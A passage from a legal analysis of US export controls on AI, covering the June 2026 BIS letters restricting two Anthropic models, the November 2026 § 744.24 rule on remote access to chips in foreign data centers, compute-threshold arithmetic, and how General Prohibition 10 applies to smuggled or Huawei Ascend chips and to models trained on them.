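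| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anthropic, for two named models | Anyone exporting the listed chips or weights | Anyone exporting the listed chips |
| Time to comply | None | Four months for most provisions | None for most companies, and 90 days for some new requirements |
| Public text | None until Bloomberg published it | Federal Register | Federal Register |
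| Public comment | None | Four months, after the rule took effect | 60 days, after the rule took effect |
| How BIS can change it | Another letter | Another rule | Another rule |

Rozenshtein attributes the use of letters to the delay that notice-and-comment rulemaking would cause. This only partly explains it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's published rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and comment. BIS could have issued a rule on dangerous models that took effect the same day, but it would have had to define those models and explain its choice publicly, and the definition might also have covered models from OpenAI and Google.

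A letter does not need such a definition, so Anthropic could tell which of its products the order covered without counting training operations or consulting benchmark scores. But the letter was precise only about the models. It treated a Canadian nurse the same as a Russian intelligence officer, and Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from Americans quickly enough to keep serving its domestic users. Two weeks later, the list of approved organizations in the second letter solved part of that problem.

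Customers had no notice and no chance to comment on how a shutdown would affect them. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Other House members had already written to the department on 18 June, calling the order "a significant new application of export control authorities" and asking what it meant for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

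Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models of concern in the 0Y521 series, the temporary category it used for satellite imagery software in 2020. A listing is nearly as fast as a letter, but it is public and applies to every developer whose model fits the description.

Judges can review either kind of control only within narrow limits, but a plaintiff can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers under the statute. The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown report that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, made that argument on 23 June when it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The company also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

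Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. A letter can shut down a product within hours, and the department can withdraw the letter before a judge rules. Published rules usually last longer and affect more companies, so a court is more likely to decide a challenge to one.

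### Whether the training chips played any part

The letter applied to two named models. None of the detailed accounts by Reuters, Mayer Brown or HEAL Security mentions the chips that Anthropic used to train them, the number of training operations or ECCN 4E091. The hardware also would not have affected US jurisdiction over an American company's model.

The second letter makes this especially clear. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and therefore the same training, but the license requirement depended on the product's name and the user's identity. From 26 to 30 June, a hospital's security team on the approved list could give a French employee access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic still needed a license to let the same employee use Fable 5.

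The chips used to train a model could matter if BIS wanted to send such a letter to a foreign developer, because section 744.22(b) applies only to items already subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore use it for the Japanese company's model in Malaysia only if a direct product rule covered the weights, for example because the data center counted as a "plant". BIS could not use the section for Kimi K3, because that model's weights are published.

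### Outputs and distilled models

Whether a model's answer is controlled depends on what the answer contains, not on whether the model itself is controlled. If a model in Virginia writes a poem for a user in Shanghai, the poem is neither software nor technology. If it writes a working accounting program, the program is software from the United States, but it is unlikely to need a license for most countries. If it produces unpublished instructions for manufacturing a chip listed under 3A090, those instructions may be controlled technology, just as if an engineer had written them.

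Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could use this principle to restrict a model through its answers, since instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology for using listed hacking tools. This theory avoids the argument over release because the user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter named the models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. To ban all foreign access on this basis, the government would also have to show that the developer's filters could not stop those answers.

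It is less clear who the exporter is when a chatbot's answer contains controlled technology. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that its customers generate and take abroad. A chatbot provider has a weaker claim to that treatment because its own model generates the answer. A cautious provider would treat itself as the exporter of any controlled technology in an answer.

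A model distilled from another model's answers does not inherit that model's status either. Its weights are new, so the usual tests of location, origin and content apply to them. If a company in Beijing collects a million answers from Fable 5 and trains its own model there, that model is foreign-made. The answers shaped its weights, but the file contains no copy of Anthropic's software, so there is probably no US content to count under the minimal-share rule. The direct product rules are unlikely to cover the model, because a general-purpose model now matches none of the control list entries they name. The company may still have broken Anthropic's terms of service. If it instead distilled the model on a server in Oregon, the new weights would be subject to the EAR as soon as it created them.

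## Controls on training models for restricted customers

A company in Beijing can train its own model without owning the chips by renting them in Malaysia, running the training over a network and downloading the finished weights. For years, US export rules did not restrict this unless someone involved knew that the model was for weapons or military intelligence. Since 19 November 2026, § 744.24 of the EAR has also required a license to supply controlled chips to a data center, or to switch chips already there to a new use, if the data center will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

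The new section restricts the computing used to train a model but does not make the finished model subject to the EAR. The rule that created the section also removed ECCN 4E091, the control list entry for model weights.

### Why renting chips was not an export

The EAR regulate items, and a company that rents out computing power does not send its customer an item. The customer sends data and a program, and the provider runs the program on its own machines and returns the results. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 put such rentals outside the EAR. Data centers could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same machines would have needed a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

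The 2009 opinion became much more important once the result of a rental could be the weights of an advanced model. Suppose that in early 2026 a company in Hangzhou rented 5,000 H200s from a Malaysian operator in Johor. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips can perform 5 × 10^25 operations in under ten months. US law could have applied at three points:

- The operator bought the chips. It needed no license in practice, because the chip rules that BIS was enforcing did not cover ordinary sales to Malaysia.
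- The operator rented them out. Under BIS's opinions, this was not an export.
- The Hangzhou company downloaded the weights. The file was foreign-made, and the ordinary direct product rules probably did not cover it.

If the Hangzhou company had instead tried to buy the chips for its subsidiary in Johor, the seller would have needed a license, as BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The company could get the same weights by renting machines it was not allowed to buy.

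BIS knew about this gap. A commenter on its 2022 chip rules had warned that renting "may give China computational access to their equivalent 'supercomputers'". In October 2023 BIS wrote that it was concerned China could use rented computing to undermine the rules, and that it was still considering how to respond. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, which quotes both passages in the National Law Review, read BIS's statement as an admission that the chip rules did not cover rentals. The AI Diffusion Rule closed part of the gap through its conditions on data centers and its red flag for cloud providers. The gap reopened in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule.

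*Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes how Chinese companies gained remote access to the chips through partnerships with data center companies in countries without a US arms embargo, many of them in Southeast Asia. Giant data centers in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

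### The policy statement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, in the same week that it gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). BIS presented it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It did not declare that renting out chips is an export. It relied instead on the catch-all controls in part 744 of the EAR, and named three activities that may need a license:

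1. Supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.
2. Changing the use or the user of chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such parties.
3. For a US person, giving any support or doing any work, knowing that it will or may assist such training.

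When the customer is Chinese, each of these needs a license only if the supplier, operator or US person knows that the model will serve a military-intelligence use or user, or a use connected with weapons of mass destruction. The statement did not affect the Hangzhou company if it was training a shopping assistant.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness when someone ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS warned in the statement that companies may not "self-blind", so an operator whose customer is a Chinese signals-intelligence institute can't protect itself by never asking what the model is for.

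The test works less well for a general-purpose model. The same weights can answer homework questions or sort intercepted messages, and the developer may not have decided during training who will get them. A data center operator can identify its customer but can seldom find out how a model will be used two years later. In practice, the statement probably affected a small group of customers with open military ties and did not affect most commercial training.

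The third activity is the broadest. The first two require chips subject to the EAR, but the rule on US persons restricts their conduct and can apply even when no US item is involved. On its face, the statement could require an American engineer in Singapore to get a license before helping a Chinese missile institute train a model on Chinese-made chips. US persons also include companies in the United States, so the same limit applies to a cloud provider in Ohio, even though its chips never leave the country.

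BIS also warned that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for D:5 or Macau customers, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully and did not know what its customer intended would have broken no rule, but BIS could still cut it off from new American chips. A data center that can't replace or add chips will struggle to stay in business, so a cautious operator had reason to turn away Chinese customers whom the regulations allowed it to serve.

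The statement was only BIS's reading of existing rules. The same week, Sheppard Mullin concluded that no US export control would restrict cloud computing as such once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone. That is compatible with BIS's statement, because the catch-all controls concern a small set of forbidden uses, while the firm was writing about the service in general. The firm suspected that officials were worried about the gap and were using guidance to cover it until they could write a new rule. It also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule had made cloud providers responsible for some of the checking, while the new guidance placed more of it on the companies that sell them chips.

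### Remote users of chips sold to China, and a bill in Congress

Chips that a US company lawfully sells to China raise the same problem, because the buyer may be a cloud company that rents them to others. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required applicants to show that the recipient checks its customers and guards against unauthorized remote access. These conditions apply to the sale of the chips and do not limit where customers may later send a model they have trained.

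The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct approach by letting BIS regulate remote access without first finding an export or a transfer. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the Senate has not passed it. In early November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues expected it or something similar to move forward, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman still listed it as upcoming legislation in *No Red Flags*.

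### What § 744.24 requires

BIS issued section 744.24 without waiting for the Senate to act. The section took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. It requires a license to export or reexport controlled chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the person doing so knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau.

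Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips concerned. According to Morrison Foerster, the items covered are those under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and related servers, software and technology.

The biggest change from 2025 is that the license requirement no longer depends on what the supplier knows about the model's purpose. The supplier needs a license even if the customer is a video game company and everyone involved is sure that the model has nothing to do with the military.

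| | Policy statement of May 2025 | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | BIS's reading of existing catch-all controls | New regulation |
| Customers | Parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau | The same, and companies with an ultimate parent there |
| Purpose of the model | Weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Any, except commercial recommender systems |
| Minimum computing power | None | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
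| Activity | Training | Training or running models, and other computing |

The older controls still apply below the threshold. An operator that knowingly trains a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency on 50 chips may need a license under the catch-all rules, even though § 744.24 does not apply.

#### Who counts as a customer

The test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts, but a French company's Shanghai office does not. A customer with only some Chinese shareholders is harder to judge. BIS expects data centers and chip sellers to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, so they should ask about minority stakes even when those stakes don't trigger the requirement.

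The rule also covers indirect access. If the Johor operator rents its chips to a broker in Singapore and the broker rents them to the Hangzhou company, the operator needs a license if it knows.

The words "to or for" also seem to cover contractors. The Japanese company that trained its own model in Malaysia is outside § 744.24, because neither it nor any parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. But if a Beijing client paid the company to train a model on 2,000 H200s, the company would be providing computing power for that client, even if the client never logged in to the machines.

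#### Chips already in place

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are already in data centers, so a rule limited to new shipments would have taken years to have much effect. BIS dealt with this by applying the rule to in-country transfers, which include changes of use.

Say an operator in Thailand installs 2,000 H200s for a local bank. The bank leaves two years later, and a Chinese company asks to use 1,500 of the chips. The chips stay where they are and nobody sells them, but under § 744.24 the new use is a transfer, and the operator needs a license before it starts. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips now, even if another company imported them.

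This lets BIS restrict a rental without calling it an export, but it fits a little awkwardly with BIS's view, which it has narrowed but not withdrawn, that providing computing power is not subject to the EAR. An operator could argue that its chips have always been used to compute for paying customers, and that only the customer has changed. BIS can answer that the regulations cover a new user as well as a new use, and that it may define forbidden uses as narrowly as it likes. BIS probably has the stronger argument, and the Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the matter if it became law.

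#### Linked data centers

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several buildings. BIS therefore adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider keeping the computing power for D:5 and Macau customers separate from the rest.

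If a customer rents from ten unrelated operators and runs ten separate experiments, the sites are probably not linked. They start to look like one facility if the customer connects them over the internet for a single training run. But each operator might know only about its own 700 chips, and in that case it would have no reason to apply for a license.

BIS has also not made clear whose use counts toward the total. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose eight unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H200s at one site. Each customer is well below the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds it. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator would count the customers together.

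#### Recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This is the only distinction in § 744.24 based on what a model does.

The exemption is valuable to Chinese retail and social media companies, which need a great deal of computing power for recommendations, but it will be hard to police. Recommender systems and chatbots can run on the same chips, so a customer that rents 3,000 H200s for recommendations could use them to train a language model at night. The operator would then need a license, because the exemption depends on the work being done. The operator may be able to detect this from the pattern of use, or it may have to rely on the customer's word.

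#### Existing services and license applications

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to D:5 or Macau companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is an unusual penalty. BIS may have chosen it because continuing an existing service involves no new shipment or change of use, so there might be no transfer to punish. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier deployments were lawful.

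BIS will consider applications case by case, which means it won't presume denial but isn't obliged to approve an application that looks harmless. Operators can't yet know how strict BIS will be, and those with Chinese tenants have to plan for a refusal.

A separate part of the same rule requires a license to send any controlled chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption appears to cover only this license requirement. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own site in Johor without a license, but it needs one if the site will provide computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers.

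### How much training fits under the threshold

Nvidia's H100 has the same TPP as the H200, about 15,800. The threshold therefore allows

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The limit applies to the chips' combined TPP. Newer chips have higher TPPs, so it takes fewer of them to reach it. For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the number is about 333.

TPP is operations per second multiplied by bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the speed of the whole group at 16 bits. That is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Training never keeps chips fully busy, and 40 percent of peak is a reasonable figure for a well-run job, which leaves 3 × 10^17. The time needed for 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 control on weights, is then

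10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

Many developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast. If they keep the chips equally busy, training takes about half as long. The table applies the same calculation to smaller jobs.

| Job | Operations | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 100 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10^22 | 21 hours | 10 hours |
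| Training DeepSeek-V3 from the beginning | 3.3 × 10^24 | 127 days | 64 days |
| Training the Japanese company's model | 5 × 10^25 | 5.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Reaching the threshold in the 2025 control on weights | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 provide a check on these estimates. On 758 chips of about the same power, that would take roughly 3,700 hours, or five months. The table is therefore somewhat optimistic, particularly in the last column, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

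A Chinese company can therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in one rented data center without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. V3 was one of the best open models at the end of 2024. It is well behind the best models of late 2026, but today's better training methods would let a company train a stronger model with the same number of operations.

Most companies do not need to train a model from scratch. Chinese developers have published the weights of strong models such as Kimi K3, and 758 H200s are more than enough to adapt one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, and the chips have about 107 terabytes of fast memory in total. A company could also distill a stronger model, doing much of that work on the same chips.

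The threshold does prevent a serious attempt to match the leading developers by training a model from scratch at one site. A model that takes ten years to train would be obsolete long before it was ready. The threshold also slows research, because developers test many small models before they commit to a large one, and these tests compete for the same chips.

#### A limit on speed instead of total computation

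Section 744.24 measures how much computing power a customer has at one time, while ECCN 4E091 measured the total number of operations used to train a model. The same training job can therefore meet one test but not the other.

A company that rents 10,000 H200s for one day performs about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, a tenth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. The operator needs a license because that many chips is far above the threshold in § 744.24. An operator that rents out 758 H200s doesn't need a license, even if the customer keeps them for a year and performs about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly 28 times as many.

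A threshold based on the number of chips is easier to enforce than one based on operations. An operator knows how many chips a customer is renting but often does not know how many operations the customer has used, how many of them went into one model, or what the customer did elsewhere. The operator also has to know before the work starts whether it needs a license, and the number of chips is in the contract. However, regulators can infer little about a particular model from whether the threshold was met.

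### What happens to the model

Section 744.24 does not change the status of a model that already exists. If the Hangzhou company finished its model in October 2026, the weights were outside the EAR then and remain so. The company can copy them from Johor to China, sell them or publish them. BIS has no list of models trained on rented chips, and developers do not have to declare such models.

The rule can still affect where the company runs the model, because the restriction covers answering users' questions as well as training. If the Hangzhou company uses 2,000 H200s in Johor to serve its customers in Southeast Asia, the operator has to get a license by 17 February 2027. Without a license, the company can cut its use to 758 chips or move the model file to machines in China. The same limit applies in Johor wherever and however the company trained the model, even if it used only Chinese-made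 chips.

The same is true of a model trained below the threshold. The weights remain an ordinary foreign-made file, and the company can make as many copies as it likes. But if the operator needs 1,000 H200s in one place to meet demand for the model, it will need a license, even though training the model required none.

If BIS grants a license, it could attach conditions, such as requiring reports on what the customer trains or forbidding training above a certain size. These conditions bind the license holder, but they would not make the weights subject to the EAR or apply to anyone who later buys them.

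Chinese companies can also get a model without renting chips to train one. If the Japanese company trains a model for its own purposes and later sells the weights to a buyer in Beijing, it has supplied a finished product, and § 744.24 does not appear to apply. If the buyer had ordered the model in advance, however, it would look like a client to which the company was providing computing power.

Hosted access is less clear. When a Beijing company sends questions to the Japanese company's model, chips in Malaysia compute the answers, which could be called "indirect access" to computing power. An ordinary subscription does not raise this question, because one subscriber would never keep 758 chips busy, but a large Chinese company that built its products on the model might. It seems better to read the rule narrowly, as not covering hosted access, because BIS wrote it mainly about data centers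 that supply computing power, and a customer who can only ask questions cannot train its own models on the chips. The Japanese company would still be wise to ask BIS first.

### BIS's reasons

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The rules on buying chips already depend on where a company has its headquarters, and renting chips provides the same computing power as buying them. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the control aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip rules.

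BIS is concerned that a military or intelligence service could use advanced models for better weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The 2025 policy statement addressed similar dangers, but it depended on somebody knowing a model's purpose in advance. A rule based on the customer's headquarters and the number of chips relies on facts that an operator can find out.

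Acting before training begins also has a practical advantage, because a data center is much easier to monitor than a file of weights. Section 744.24 requires much less of allied developers than the 2025 control on weights did, because it targets only customers from embargoed countries and Macau. It requires more than the 2025 control did of data centers that serve Chinese customers.

A company that rents chips in Malaysia has less secure access than one that owns chips in China and can use them for years, whatever the United States does next. The Malaysian operator can close the renter's account, and the US government can put pressure on the operator. Someone could reasonably prefer that Chinese developers rent American chips, which leaves records with a foreign company, rather than develop an alternative at home. But this advantage disappears when training ends, because the customer takes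 the weights and no longer needs those particular chips.

### Objections to the rule

Before the rule came out, Patel and colleagues supported some restrictions but argued that badly designed ones would damage American interests and that politicians had not thought through the consequences. Parekh defends the old arrangement more directly. He considers the Malaysian data centers part of a system that the US government chose for good reasons and that let American companies keep selling while the chips stayed out of China.

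Within about two weeks of the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Nanos and colleagues relay this report and others that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. They estimate that the trade involved is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. Much of this disruption is probably a reaction to the new licensing of shipments to those countries and to worries about smuggling, so it is hard to say how much § 744.24 contributed.

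Another worry is that cloud operators will buy chips from non-American suppliers. In 2025 Sheppard Mullin pointed out that cloud companies in Southeast Asia want to sell to China, the largest customer in their region, and might choose Huawei's chips over American ones if that allowed them to. The argument has some merit because the license requirement applies only to chips subject to the EAR, but how much depends on how many advanced chips Huawei can make and spare for export. Chinese developers are still eager to rent Nvidia chips abroad, so Huawei's supply is evidently not meeting their needs at home.

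Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. Operators can fairly complain that they had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, and that an operator with several connected sites cannot easily tell whether it is above 12,000,000 TPP. The fixed threshold will also become outdated. It equals 758 H200s in 2026, but each new generation of chips will fit the same computing power into fewer machines, so a modest order for one customer could later require a license.

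BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The outside authorship may help explain some of the rule's loose wording, and it could make operators less sure that BIS's licensing staff will read the text as its writers intended. It does not affect the rule's legal force, because BIS issued the rule under its own powers.

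The rule also allows Chinese companies to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues observe. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips shipped from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Ohio. The May 2025 policy on US persons does apply within the United States, but only to someone who knows about a weapons or military-intelligence use.

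American officials can inspect a site in Ohio far more easily than one in Johor, which is some reason to worry less about the Ohio site. Weights that the Hangzhou company trains in Ohio are also subject to the EAR as soon as they exist, unlike weights it trains in Johor. Oddly, now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, the company could normally still download the Ohio weights to Hangzhou without a license, provided that it had no military connection and BIS had not sent a letter forbidding the download.

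## Models trained on chips obtained or used unlawfully

The examples so far involve lawfully obtained chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bans dealing in an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it, so it can be illegal to keep using a smuggled chip. The prohibition probably does not restrict a model trained on that chip, and no US authority appears to have acted against a model because of how its developer got the chips.

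### The wording of General Prohibition 10

The text in BIS's *Part 736* has three elements: an item, a list of dealings, and knowledge.

The item must be subject to the EAR, and someone must have exported, reexported or transferred it, or be about to. The violation must also have occurred "in connection with the item". An H200 that a broker sends from Singapore to Shanghai without a license meets these conditions, because the chip is subject to the EAR wherever it is and the violation concerns that chip.

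The forbidden dealings include almost anything a person could do with a chip, such as buying, selling, financing, moving, storing, lending, servicing or using it. Training a model counts as use. The list also includes disposal, so a company that discovers it has smuggled chips should ask BIS before throwing them away. The list does not mention dealing in something the chip produced.

No license exception is available, but BIS can authorize these dealings. The statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, allows them with valid authorization. BIS words the ban slightly more broadly in its own list of violations, at § 764.2(e). That version also covers negotiating to facilitate such dealings, and it includes items subject to the EAR even if nobody has exported them.

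Whether a dealing breaks the prohibition depends on what the person knows, or is aware is highly probable, at the time. A developer that buys chips in good faith and trains a model on them has not broken the prohibition, but if it later learns that the seller smuggled them, any further use may be a violation. A general news report about smuggling does not give a company knowledge about its own servers, though a report that names its supplier would make it hard to claim ignorance.

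The prohibition also applies to foreigners. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a provision on goods sent to Libya, restates the prohibition as applying to everyone, including "a non-U.S. Third Party". A company in Shenzhen that knowingly uses smuggled H200s is therefore breaking US law, although the United States can do little about it unless the company has property, business or staff that US authorities can reach.

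### The chip, the data center, the weights and the user

Suppose a broker sends 4,000 H200s to a data center in Shenzhen without a license. A developer in Hangzhou rents them, trains a closed model and sells a copy of the weights to a bank in Singapore. Everyone involved knows the chips were exported without a license. The table shows how General Prohibition 10 would probably apply to each item.

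| Item | Subject to the EAR | Effect of General Prohibition 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The smuggled chips | Yes | Nobody may use, store, sell or service them without permission |
| Lawfully obtained equipment in the same data center | Depends on the item | None |
| Weights in China or Singapore | Probably not | None |
| A copy of the weights in Oregon | Yes | Probably none, but the wording leaves some doubt |
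| The weights, if the developer publishes them | No | None |

The data center operator is clearly in violation because it stores and uses the chips. The developer's position is a little less certain because it only rents them. Under BIS's older opinions, computing power is outside the EAR, but a chip is an item, and the prohibition covers using an item even when nobody exports anything. The developer could argue that only the operator uses the chips, but that defense is weak for a customer that controls 4,000 chips for months.

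Someone who types a question into a chatbot has a much better defense. The question may run on a smuggled chip, but the user does not choose or control the chip. If asking a question counted as use, millions of people could become violators by using the chatbot after reading news reports that its chips were smuggled. The issue also disappears if the developer moves its model to lawful chips, even though the model's training history stays the same.

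The bank in Singapore has bought model weights, not chips. If the weights are not subject to the EAR, the prohibition does not apply to them, even if the bank knows the chips were obtained or used unlawfully.

The copy in Oregon is the hardest case, because weights in the United States are subject to the EAR. A prosecutor could argue that knowingly training on smuggled chips is a violation, and that it occurred "in connection with" the weights because it created them. The wording permits this argument, but read that broadly, it would also cover every spreadsheet saved on a smuggled laptop, and BIS would have had little need for its 2025 rule on weights. Courts also tend to read unclear criminal provisions in the defendant's favor. The narrower reading seems better, though a company that holds such a copy and knows its history would be wise to ask BIS.

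General Prohibition 10 can apply directly to model weights if someone exports them unlawfully. If an engineer had sent the weights of Mythos 5 abroad without a license while the June 2026 letter was in force, anyone who knowingly used that copy would have violated the prohibition. The letter's later withdrawal would not have erased the engineer's violation.

### Banning the chip or banning what it made

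US laws that ban products because of how they were made contain wording that General Prohibition 10 lacks. The Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports of goods made "wholly or in part" by forced labor, so a shirt can be barred at the border because of how it was made. The 2025 direct product rule for weights, § 734.9(l), worked similarly.

Such a ban would also be hard to apply to a model trained on a mix of lawful and unlawful chips. In a large training run, the chips work on different batches of data, and software combines the adjustments they calculate before changing the model's weights. If 500 of a developer's 10,000 chips were smuggled, no one could pick out 5 percent of the weights as the part those chips produced. A rule would have to treat the whole model as unlawful however few of the chips were smuggled, or set a minimum share of smuggled chips for the ban to apply.

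The benefit from those 500 chips could be quite small. If training took 90 days with all 10,000 chips, the lawful ones alone would have needed

90 × 10,000 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 95 days

A developer that used only smuggled chips gains far more, because it might otherwise have had no model at all. In either case, the developer keeps the weights even if the authorities seize the chips the day after training ends. General Prohibition 10 can stop the developer from using those chips to train further or to run its model, but it does not take away what the developer has already gained.

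### Models trained or run on Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS applied General Prohibition 10 to advanced chips from Chinese companies. Many of these chips have never entered the United States, but the foreign direct product rules can still cover them, especially when Huawei or another specially marked company on the Entity List is involved.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* explains why BIS presumes that a violation occurred before a chip covered by its guidance reached its first customer. Companies with footnote 1 or footnote 4 designations may have produced, bought or ordered the chip, or otherwise taken part in the transaction, and BIS considers it likely that the work required licenses that nobody requested. The guidance covers any chip from a Chinese company that meets the limits in ECCN 3A090, and it lists Huawei's Ascend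 910B, 910C and 910D as examples.

Outside analysts put the 910C at about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of

780 × 16 ≈ 12,500

This is more than two and a half times the limit of 4,800 and about four-fifths of the H200's score.

The guidance makes it difficult for a user to deny knowledge, because BIS has announced what it believes about these chips. The Commerce Department at first went further, saying in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about risks. The softer version is easier to defend, since BIS would still have to prove that a particular chip was subject to the EAR and that someone had made or sold it without a required license. According to Kirkland & Ellis, a buyer without its own authorization should confirm with the supplier that the chip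 and the technology used to produce it were authorized, though few buyers are likely to get a convincing answer.

For a model, the guidance has different effects on training, running and downloading:

- A company in Malaysia that trains a model on Ascend 910Cs is using the chips, and so risks a violation.
- The same company takes the same risk if it runs an American model on them, even one that its developer trained entirely on lawful Nvidia chips.
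- Someone who downloads a model trained on Ascend chips and runs it on other hardware is not using an Ascend chip.

In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu published GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei Ascend hardware. A design studio in New York can download the weights and run them on an Nvidia card. The weights are not subject to the EAR because they are published, and the studio does not use the Ascend chips that BIS warned about.

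The one exception is that BIS will not pursue a company that obtains a chip solely to find out its technical capabilities, for example through destructive testing. A laboratory could probably time a short training run on one chip for this purpose, but could not keep the resulting model as a product. The exception refers to the individual chip, so testing a whole cluster might fall outside it.

China's commerce ministry responded by warning that companies helping to carry out the US guidance might break Chinese law. A multinational that refuses to use Ascend chips in China may therefore face legal risk there. BIS does not appear to have brought a public case against anyone merely for using an Ascend chip.

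### Chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

Chips can reach a data center unlawfully without being smuggled. A seller may ship them openly to a company in Malaysia whose parent is in China, and misjudge how the parent's location affects the license required.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that chips for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, need a license wherever the company operates. The requirement dates from November 2023. For the more powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it from § 744.23 to § 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some sellers were unsure whether the older requirement had been suspended too.

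NTD points out in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* that the Commerce Department had created the opening itself. It is unclear how many chips sellers exported during that year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* that the confusion may have led companies to break the rules unintentionally.

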